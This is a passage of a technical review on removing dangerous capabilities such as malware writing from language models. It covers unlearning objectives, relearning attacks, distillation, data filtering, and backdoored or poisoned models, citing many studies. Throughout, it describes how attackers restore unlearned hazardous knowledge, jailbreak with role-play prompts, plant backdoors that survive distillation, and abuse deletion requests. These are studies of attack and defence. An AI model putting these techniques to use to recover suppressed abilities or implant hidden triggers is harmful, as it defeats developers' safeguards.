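These two examples show that a system can do only one thing and still be easy to exploit. KataGo's mistakes occur in its Go play, which is its equivalent of `read_png` and the part its owner needs. The examples don't prove that narrowness makes a model easier to mislead, because the experiments didn't compare KataGo with a general model that plays Go equally well. Such a model might have the same weakness or a worse one.

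### Matching the restriction to the attack

Narrowness therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who wants a wrong answer, although it can limit the consequences, which in KataGo's case are a lost game of Go.

Attackers cannot get harmful output from a model that never learned to produce it. The Go program KataGo, for example, cannot write malware, whatever moves its opponent plays. This applies only to models trained narrowly from the start, not to the review summarisers or the general models that Yunis and colleagues restricted.

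The evidence that narrow models are harder to exploit is strongest for attackers who want to control what a system does. Removing unneeded tools and leaving out instruction tuning both made injections succeed far less often. The remaining attacks on an agent with few tools go through the tools its job requires. If the shop's assistant has to issue refunds, the shop can't remove the refund tool, but it can have ordinary code check the amount and the recipient before any money leaves the account.

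## Unlearning after training, and how it is undone

The shop's assistant runs on a general model that learned to write malware before the shop started using it. Unlearning is an attempt to remove such an ability from a finished model by training it further. The developer needs a forget set, which is text that illustrates the unwanted ability, and a retain set, which illustrates abilities worth keeping. Both sets can be tiny. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed abilities almost completely with labelled text amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. If unlearning worked, it would be far cheaper than filtering all of that data and pretraining again.

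### Three unlearning objectives

Training lowers a measure of error called a loss, and unlearning methods differ mainly in the loss they use. The usual loss for a language model is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9.

Gradient difference combines the cross-entropy on the two sets of text:

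L = −L_forget + L_retain

Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget text while it continues to train on the retain text. Lee and colleagues tried this on a small model that had learned English and Korean, with Korean as the forget domain. The loss on English barely moved, from 4.9 to 5.1, while the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35.1. Guessing at random from the model's vocabulary would have given a loss of about 12.5. The model became much worse than random at predicting Korean because the formula sets no limit on how far training can raise the forget loss. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, warn that the forget term used alone can produce arbitrarily large changes and wreck the model.

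Maximum entropy has a natural stopping point:

L = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform measures how far the model's predictions on forget text are from giving every token the same probability. In the Korean experiment, the loss levelled off at 12.4, almost exactly the loss from random guessing, and the model's English was again nearly unharmed. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues object that this method keeps adjusting predictions that are already close to uniform, which needlessly disturbs weights that other abilities also use. Their own version stops adjusting the prediction for a token once the model is uncertain enough about it.

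Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the activations inside the model. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss, apart from two weighting constants, as:

L = ‖z_f − c·u‖² + ‖z_r − z_r⁰‖²

Here z_f and z_r are the activations at a chosen layer on forget text and retain text, and z_r⁰ is the original model's activations on the retain text. The direction u is chosen at random once, and c sets how far training pushes the forget-text activations along it. Training moves those activations towards this meaningless target, so later layers receive something close to noise. It also keeps the activations on retain text where they were.

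Gradient difference and maximum entropy specify only the model's outputs, and any change in the weights that produces those outputs will satisfy them. RMU specifies the activations partway through the model. None of the three losses measures whether the weights still hold what the model learned from the forget data.

A test of the forget domain does not measure this either. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. Maximum entropy cut accuracy on the unwanted operations from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on the others fell from 88% to 80%. RMU did worse, with 7% and 62%. Low accuracy on multiplication could mean that the model has no means of multiplying, or that it works out the product and then scrambles it on the way to the output.

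### Copying a model that never learned

Lee and colleagues then tested this kind of unlearning under the best possible conditions. They trained an oracle, a model that had never seen the data to be forgotten, and taught an ordinary model to copy its outputs.

The language experiment used two models with 100 million parameters each. The reference model trained on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the oracle trained only on the English. The arithmetic experiment used models with 300 million parameters. The reference model trained on all four operations mixed with English text, and the oracle trained on addition, subtraction and extra English. The problems were equations such as 36 / 9 = 4 and short word problems about marbles and cookies.

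They next trained the reference model to minimise its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the oracle:

KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) is the oracle's probability for token t, Q(t) is the copy's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. The training text included the forget domain, so the copy learned to match the oracle's poor Korean. Lee and colleagues also trained a second copy the same way, starting from random weights, and the divergence fell almost to zero in both copies.

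Finally, they trained the oracle and both copies on the forget data for 500 steps. In the language experiment, they used about eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean the reference model had originally learned from. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and at every point counted the result from the rate that had worked best for the attacker.

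| Model | Starting point | Behaviour before the attack | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | trained without the forget data | no Korean, or no multiplication and division | slow |
| Copy of the oracle | reference model | almost identical to the oracle's | much faster |
| Copy of the oracle | random weights | almost identical to the oracle's | about as slow as the oracle |

The pattern held for both Korean and arithmetic at every learning rate. The two copies had the same teacher and ended up behaving nearly the same, but they started from different weights. The copy made from the reference model must therefore have kept some of its old ability, even though its outputs did not show it.

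Suppose a network has a group of neurons that computes products and passes the result to the output through a single weight, g. If training sets g to zero, the network gives the same answers as one without those neurons. Further training on multiplication only has to raise g again, whereas a network without those neurons has to learn to multiply. A real model is unlikely to have a single weight like g, but unlearning could have the same effect by disabling many small connections.

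Developers who unlearn a capability normally have no oracle to copy, and the outputs they train towards are cruder. If even a near-perfect copy keeps the capability in its weights, good answers on any number of tests cannot certify removal. These models were small and their skills simple, so the experiment doesn't show how much a large model would keep. The copy that started from random weights suggests that distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one could remove the capability, but that means training a new model.

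### How little it takes to bring a capability back

Earlier research on larger models had found similar results. Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that retraining an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts brought back most of the others. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues restored most of the hazardous knowledge to an RMU model with as few as ten unrelated examples. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), they concluded that unlearning hid knowledge in much the same way as refusal training does.

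Retraining on innocuous data can bring back what a model has unlearned. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters, after which it reproduced the passage. The obvious explanation is that the model recovers the passage because the new text is on a related topic. A later benchmark seemed to confirm this, since closely related text brought back more than loosely related text did.

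Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The collections of text differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. When they gave every collection the same number of steps and recorded the peak recovery, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, even "lorem ipsum" filler led to about as much recovery as text about the characters.

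They then tested another explanation using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After a model had unlearned ten of these authors, the researchers tried to recover the ten full names by training it on one of two datasets. One contained other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different people's full names, worded like the questions about the forgotten names. With all three unlearning methods tested, training on the similarly worded questions recovered more of the forgotten names. In one case, a few updates on these questions recovered names, while many updates on the ten authors' birthplaces and occupations recovered none.

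Training on sentences with the same form changed the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten sentences would have. The unlearning had apparently suppressed a way of answering along with the facts. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set into many different forms before unlearning, which greatly reduced this kind of recovery and did less damage to the rest of the model.

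### Changes that are harder to reverse

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why relearning is so quick. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the model's activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation on text the model was meant to forget, and many minor directions accounted for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Retraining reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

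With a simplified, linear model of training, they derived a formula for the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 90% of the change along some dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed about 2%, and getting to 90% there would take a hundred times as many steps. So an unlearning method would do better to make its changes where activations vary least.

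Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. To test this, they split the forget set into two parts with as little shared information as possible. The model unlearned both parts, the attacker retrained it on one, and the researchers tested it on the other, so any improvement had to come mainly from knowledge still in the weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for RMU and for the new method combined with two techniques that Sondej and Yang published in 2025. Guessing would score about 25% on the WMDP questions.

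| Test | Original model | RMU, unlearned | RMU, retrained | Combination, unlearned | Combination, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates of historical events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

This is a large improvement, since retraining restored most of what RMU had removed but only a few points of what the combination had removed. The combination also did little harm to general knowledge, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by at most 1.3 points. Much of the improvement comes from Sondej and Yang's techniques, which alone held the retrained computer-security score to 37.2%. The tests covered retraining but not jailbreaks, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of a field better than they measure a skill such as writing malware.

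Under the definition of removal, an unlearned model should be compared with an oracle, a model that never had the knowledge. An oracle for Llama-3.1-8B would require pretraining it again, but one for a small model and invented authors takes little compute. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the invented authors in TOFU. It measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete after seeing the beginning. A score of 0.75 means that the model needs only the first quarter. The attacker retrained each model on the forgotten answers mixed with harmless ones, so even the oracle gradually learned the forgotten answers.

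| Passes through the attacker's data | Oracle | RMU | NPO | Chen and colleagues' pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

NPO, or negative preference optimisation, treats the answers to be forgotten as rejected replies. The pruning method sets 3% of the weights in part of each layer to zero, choosing those that matter much more to the forget data than to the retain data. The rationale is that training changes a weight only if the training text activates the weight's input, so training on harmless text should leave these weights at zero. This argument is weaker against an attacker who has the forgotten material, as the attacker in the table does.

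None of the three methods had removed the answers. Before the attack, the RMU model had the best score, ahead of even the oracle's, but after one pass it had recovered more than the oracle learned in ten. The pruned model was the most resistant of the unlearned models, but it still recovered about as much in one pass as the oracle learned in five. Its resistance also came with a large loss of general usefulness, on which it scored 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the oracle and 0.57 for the NPO model.

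A model can also look resistant because the attack was too weak or because unlearning damaged the model. Some of the attack settings Chen and colleagues tried recovered nothing from any model, including RMU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that several models regained little on WMDP because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour, while the RMU model, which still worked, regained 27 percentage points.

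The newest methods have narrowed the gap with the oracle. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes models relearn more slowly than older methods do, but it still falls short of retraining without the data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods leave the knowledge readable in the model's activations, and proposes training the model until a probe can no longer find it there. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) comes closest to the oracle, with a method that changes each weight matrix as a whole instead of number by number. Combined with NPO, it stayed close to the oracle throughout a relearning attack. But that attacker had only a tenth of the forgotten material, and the pruned model in the table also looked much closer to its oracle after one pass than after ten. An attacker now needs more than a handful of examples to recover a capability,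 but these results do not show that recovery takes as much training as teaching the capability from scratch.

### Attackers who can only type

Relearning requires access to the weights. A company that keeps its weights private could therefore argue that suppression is good enough, because an attacker who can only chat with the model cannot fine-tune it.

Results on RMU partly support this reply. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that RMU models resisted an automated attack that searches for a prompt word by word. The attack relies on gradients, which RMU had made uninformative. Łucki and colleagues found that starting an RMU model's response with part of a correct answer did not help it continue, because the noise in its activations persisted.

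Other methods are vulnerable to prompts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four that work by fine-tuning. The models seemed to have forgotten when questioned directly, but role-playing prompts succeeded about 80% of the time on average, and rephrased questions about 70%. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) describes tests on 40 TOFU questions in which the user first supplied other facts about the same invented author. A single exchange of this kind completely undid one popular method, a simplified form of NPO. A newer method called EASE leaked almost nothing in the same test, so this weakness is not inevitable. However, recalling an invented author's birthplace is very different from writing working malware, so results for one are weak evidence about the other.

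The reply also assumes that nobody else fine-tunes the model, but owners routinely do. Chen and colleagues used RMU to lower the score of Zephyr-7B, another open-weight model, on WMDP's computer-security questions from 44.6% to 27.0%. One pass of training on harmless text raised it back to 42.4%. If the shop fine-tuned an unlearned assistant on new customer questions, it might accidentally restore the malware ability, and anyone who could chat with the assistant could then use it. The shop would have to repeat the tests after every update.

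### Faults that unlearning adds

Some debloated programs failed on unusual inputs, and unlearned models can fail on harmless questions that contain a word from the forget domain.

Dang and colleagues tested this by replacing one of the wrong options in MMLU questions with the name of the virus that causes Covid-19, a frequent term in WMDP's biology forget set. A model unlearned with RMU scored 19% lower than the original model on these questions. Two variants of RMU scored 21% and 30% lower, and six methods based on preference training scored about 43% lower on average. The unlearned models did much better on ordinary MMLU questions, so a standard check of general ability would have missed the fault.

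The researchers compare this to a backdoor because unlearning teaches the model to respond to certain words with disrupted activations, so those words act as triggers wherever they appear. Łucki and colleagues saw this in RMU, where the noise began at the first hazardous term and continued through every later token. Dang and colleagues found that pushing the activations further during unlearning made the fault worse. They partly repaired it by adding a little random noise to the targets for retain text. This recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants and about half for the preference methods.

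Their study covered words that appear by accident, but an attacker could also plant them. A competitor might put such a word in a product review to spoil the shop's automatic summary. The original model would have handled the same review without trouble, so in this respect unlearning has given attackers a new way to make the model fail.

Unlearning can also add an entry point. Privacy laws give people a right to have personal data deleted, and a company that honours such requests by unlearning lets outsiders influence its model's weights. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes a kind of denial-of-service attack in which a rapid stream of requests could degrade a model far beyond the material named in them. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites attacks that make a model worse at almost everything by linking common, harmless words to forgetting. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards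 Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, designed requests that make a model give wrong answers supported by coherent but misleading reasoning.

An unlearning request can do damage even if everything in it is legitimate. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exploited superposition, the overlap between features that share neurons. They took a target that a company would want to keep, such as a medical term or a demographic group, and looked for people, places and things that the company would agree to delete and whose activations overlapped strongly with the target's. They then had the model unlearn these items and scored its answers about the target from 0 to 1.

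In the worst case, with Llama-3.1-8B and demographic groups, the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.28, although no request had named any of the groups. Across all the experiments, scores fell by 0.33 for targets and 0.08 for unrelated items. Requests of the same size for randomly chosen items lowered the targets' scores by only 0.05, so the overlap caused most of the loss. The attack also worked, though often less strongly, when the attacker had no access to the model's internals and had to choose the items using a related model. The company's usual check would not detect the damage, because it covers only the items in the request.

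A developer that chooses its own forget set does not open this channel to outsiders, but it may still cause the same damage by accident, since the overlap exists whoever picks the material. Li and colleagues built a defence that looks for items at risk of damage before unlearning and retrains the model on them afterwards, while trying to keep the deleted items suppressed. In one test on general facts, the defence raised the score for the damaged targets from 0.50 to 0.80, close to the original 0.84. It also raised the score for the items the model was supposed to have forgotten, from 0.38 to 0.59.

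## What distillation leaves behind and what it carries over

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to make small models that are cheap to run. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as recent examples. Distillation also looks like a promising way to remove a capability. A model trained to unlearn how to write malware may still have that ability somewhere in its weights, but a student learns from the model's outputs and doesn't need to inherit its weights.

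A student model might learn only what the teacher shows it, and so lack any ability the teacher never displays, much as a debloating tool removes code that no sample run used. Or the teacher's outputs might carry more than anyone can see in them, and the student would inherit hidden weaknesses along with the skills. Experiments have produced both results, and the student's starting weights explain much of the difference.

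### Hard and soft targets

In sequence distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has written. In logit distillation, it trains to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The teacher calculates these probabilities from raw scores called logits. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose the shop's assistant is the teacher, the text so far is "You can return the lamp within 30", and only four words could come next.

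| Next word | Teacher's score | Hard target | Soft target, T = 1 | Soft target, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| days | 6 | 100% | 87.5% | 68% |
| working | 4 | 0% | 11.8% | 25% |
| minutes | 1 | 0% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| lamps | −2 | 0% | 0.03% | 1.2% |

From the hard target, the student learns only that "days" came next. From the soft targets, it also learns that "working" was a reasonable choice and that "minutes" was a better one than "lamps". A common loss combines the two kinds of target:

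L = (1 − w) × cross-entropy + w × KL

The cross-entropy uses the hard target, and KL is the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities at the chosen temperature. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a weight w of 0.5 and a temperature of 2. With those settings, an untrained student that gives all four words the same probability has a cross-entropy of 1.39 and a divergence of 0.56, so its loss is 0.97.

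Soft targets can carry information that is missing from the training examples. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teacher networks memorised a set of inputs and labels. Students trained on the teachers' soft targets for only some of those inputs also learned something about the rest. So even if a student copies only what it is shown, a developer can't tell what that is by reading the training text.

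### A defence that only looked strong

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence against adversarial examples. They trained an image classifier at a high temperature, trained a second network of the same design on its soft targets, and then ran the second network at a temperature of 1. This defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%.

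In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner fooled distilled networks with a 100% success rate. Training at a temperature of 100 makes a network's raw scores about 100 times larger than usual. The two-point gap between "days" and "working" becomes 200 points, and when the temperature is set back to 1, "working" has a probability of about one in 10^87. A computer rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero. Earlier attacks failed because they used the gradient to decide which pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores instead.

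The distilled networks were still easy to fool; only the usual method of finding inputs that fool them had stopped working. RMU models resisted gradient-based prompt searches for a similar reason. Testing whether distillation removes a capability therefore requires attacks adapted to the distilled model.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues tested such a claim with relearning. They started with models in which gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU had suppressed either Korean or multiplication and division. They distilled each model into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture. The student trained on the original data mixture, including the forget domain, for as many steps as the original model. When the suppressed domain was Korean, the student therefore trained on Korean text by copying a teacher that could no longer predict it.

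The distilled students relearned the forget domain much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. This held even at the learning rate that worked best for the attacker. A likely reason is that a new network can learn to match the teacher's answers without developing whatever hidden mechanisms the teacher still has.

Distillation helped least with RMU on arithmetic, though the student still resisted relearning better than its teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation depends on the quality of the unlearning. RMU had left this teacher with some ability to multiply and divide and had badly damaged its addition and subtraction, and a student copies both faults.

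This approach requires less labelling than filtering the pretraining data, because the unlearning step needs very little labelled text. It doesn't save computing, because the developer then has to train a whole new model. However, a developer who was going to distil the model anyway has little extra work to do.

Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it and then repairs the damage by distillation. The damaged weights are:

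θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random numbers like those that developers use to start a new network. The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. If a weight is 0.8, its random number is −0.5, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.5), or 0.29. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 produces an entirely new start.

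The damaged model then trains to match the unlearned one until it recovers 95% of its performance on the retain domain, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. A higher α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights alone could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute.

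Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on a larger model, Google's open-weight Gemma-2-2B, using the biology and computer-security questions in the WMDP proxy test. They attacked the model in seven ways, varying the data mixture and learning rate. UNDO slowed relearning on both subjects, whether the developer had first used maximum entropy or RMU. But it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods offered a similar balance between resistance and usefulness.

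Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally pretrained on. They expect a developer with more computing power and the original data to do better. That is plausible given the smaller experiments, but they did not test it on Gemma.

### Backdoors and jailbreaks

Experiments with ordinary backdoors partly support the view that a student learns only what it is shown. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 into clean ones, using a standard set of harmless instructions. Hidden triggers made the teachers answer harmful requests 10% to 93% of the time. With the same triggers, the students answered them less than 6% of the time, and for half of the backdoors the trigger didn't raise the students' usual rate of harmful answers. The trigger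 words rarely appeared in the instructions, so distillation gave the students almost no information about them.

De Muri and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because the makers of those backdoors had not planned for distillation. When De Muri's team designed backdoors to survive it, the triggers worked on student models up to about 60% of the time, even though the distillation data looked clean. Liu and colleagues had found the same weakness in pruning, which removed backdoors well until an attacker planned for it.

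Mansurov and colleagues compared the two kinds of distillation using a backdoor that made the teacher refuse ordinary requests. Their most transferable trigger followed De Muri and colleagues' approach. Students trained on the teacher's text refused at most 3% of requests containing the trigger. Matching the teacher's probabilities (soft targets) makes distillation more efficient, but students trained this way on the same ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5% of such requests, without having seen any examples of the backdoor.

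The transfer of knowledge depended less on the method. In the same study, teachers that had trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, raised their students' scores by an average of 3.2 percentage points, even when the students trained only on number sequences the teachers had written. Some of this gain probably didn't come from the teachers' GPQA training, because the smallest student gained 3.5 points from such a teacher and 2.0 from one that had never trained on the test. For that student, the evidence from an easier science test, ARC-Challenge, is stronger. It scored 56% after training on number sequences from a teacher that had studied practice questions, and 47% with an ordinary teacher. But the larger Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC-Challenge.

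A student's backdoor may also come from the training data rather than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues put a trigger in 150 of the 3,000 prompts they used for distillation. They then trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using a fixed refusal as the answer to prompts with the trigger and human-written answers for the rest. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as through distillation, while a smaller Qwen student needed the teacher.

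Distillation sometimes made a backdoor less precise. When the trigger could appear anywhere in a prompt, Gemma teachers refused 14% of prompts that contained a similar but wrong string, and their students refused 26%. Testing such a student only with the correct trigger would miss some inputs that set off the backdoor.

The evidence on jailbreaks is mixed too. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that distillation made students' activations more like their teachers' in all three pairs of models tested, and that jailbreaks also transferred better between the models. An attacker could therefore practise on one model before attacking the other, much as they can with the public parent of a fine-tuned model.

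Distillation can also weaken a student's existing refusals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that one kind of attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after the model was trained to reason on DeepSeek's outputs. Some Qwen models became more resistant after the same kind of distillation. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers tried to make models safer by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, but the students became easier to jailbreak. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini itself only 3.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that distillation may magnify a teacher's small flaws. They also note that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken refusals, so the students may have lost their own safety training instead of inheriting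 a weakness.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is surprising evidence that distillation can carry over a teacher's traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it often chooses cats.

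Liking cats is a simple trait that a sentence in the prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a skill could pass to a student in the same way. They invented an arbitrary function that turns four numbers into four others, so the model could not have learned it in pretraining. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions, and the researchers removed everything containing digits or words related to the task. They trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on what remained.

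The student's answers accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned to reply with four numbers but did no better than always guessing the average.

A skill the student already had in weak form transferred more easily. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, without access to the teacher's probabilities. They also passed on a backdoor through number sequences. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, but never for a man's name.

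Given these results, a developer can't assume that distilling a model on carefully filtered text leaves the malware ability behind. However, the transfer was partial in every case and sensitive to the set-up. The researchers strengthened it by training only certain parts of the models, which is unusual in practice. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and often when the opening instruction differed between training and testing. They consider it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Later work on a smaller model, however, found subliminal learning even when all the weights were trained.

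### Where the student starts

Lee and colleagues' student models did not acquire a capability that remained in their teachers' weights, while Dubiński and colleagues' student models acquired one from text unrelated to it. A major difference is that Lee's students began with random weights and Dubiński's began as copies of the teacher's original model.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why this matters. Two copies start with the same weights, and training moves one of them, the teacher, in a direction that gives it a trait. If the other copy learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs, it tends to move in a similar direction and picks up some of the trait as well. For one small step of training, the effect on the student is:

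change in trait loss ≈ −η (g_trait · g_distill)

The trait loss measures how badly the student performs the trait, and η is the step size. The gradients g_trait and g_distill point in the directions in which the trait loss and the imitation loss rise fastest. If their dot product is positive, the student also learns the trait as it learns to imitate.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether this continues over many steps. The teacher and student were small networks with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised real digits with 55% accuracy.

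The two gradients were nearly at right angles throughout training, but they pointed slightly in the same direction on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that also helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The student still learned to match the meaningless outputs just as well.

A student with different starting weights must change them differently to produce the same outputs, so imitating the teacher is less likely to give it the teacher's trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a student mainly learns to add one direction to its activations, and a direction that represents "cats" in one model represents something else in another. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter counting did not transfer when they trained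 a different company's model on their teacher's answers. The model scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after, although it reached 81% when they taught it the task directly.

But the teacher and student don't strictly need to share a starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with animal preferences and number sequences, using small research models called Pythia. The table shows how often a student favored the teacher's animal more than every student in the control group did. The last column gives those students' median rise in the probability of naming that animal.

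| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| the whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| order of the pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect was far weaker between different models but did not vanish. In a second family of models, it was not clearly stronger between models that shared only their starting weights than between models that shared neither starting weights nor pretraining data. So for pretrained models, sharing the same finished model seems to matter more than sharing the same random starting weights.

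When Tang and colleagues used soft targets instead, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing the teacher's model gave students no consistent advantage. This still fits the theory, because the soft targets included probabilities for animal names. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed the animal names, almost none of the preference passed from one Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed between copies of the same model. New starting weights therefore do not protect against information that the teacher's probabilities openly contain, but they seem to block much of what passes through unrelated outputs.

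The backdoor results from Mansurov and colleagues follow the same pattern. When trained with soft targets on ordinary instructions, students that started from the teacher's base model refused 69% and 85.5% of the triggered requests, while smaller students from the same families refused 19% and 56.5%. The students also differed in capacity, so their starting weights may not fully explain the gap.

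A student that starts from the old model's weights can keep the capability, as one of Lee and colleagues' copies of the oracle did. UNDO with a low α has the same weakness because it leaves much of the old model in place.

A developer who wants to leave a capability behind would therefore do best to start the student from random weights, after using unlearning to remove as much of the capability as possible from the teacher's outputs. But Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher because this makes distillation work better. Starting from a different pretrained model avoids the teacher's weights, but if that model was pretrained on text about malware, the student can write malware before distillation begins.

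## Leaving the data out of training

A developer who pretrains a model can keep text about malware out of the training data, so that the model never learns to write it. A model trained on perfectly filtered data would have no suppressed ability for an attacker to restore, like the oracle models used for comparison in the relearning experiments. Real filters miss some relevant text and discard some harmless text, so developers can only approximate such a model. They also have to choose what to leave out before a long and expensive training run, whereas they can apply unlearning after the model is trained.

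### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on biology, using the WMDP proxy questions. The makers of WMDP had also assembled 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which gave the researchers examples of what to remove. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every training document for terms from a list and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. A large language model drew up the list by reading about 15,000 of the papers and picking out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The final list had 6,178 terms, and about 92% of documents pass this stage.
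2. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to be about the unwanted subject. The filter removes the document if the estimate is above a set threshold.

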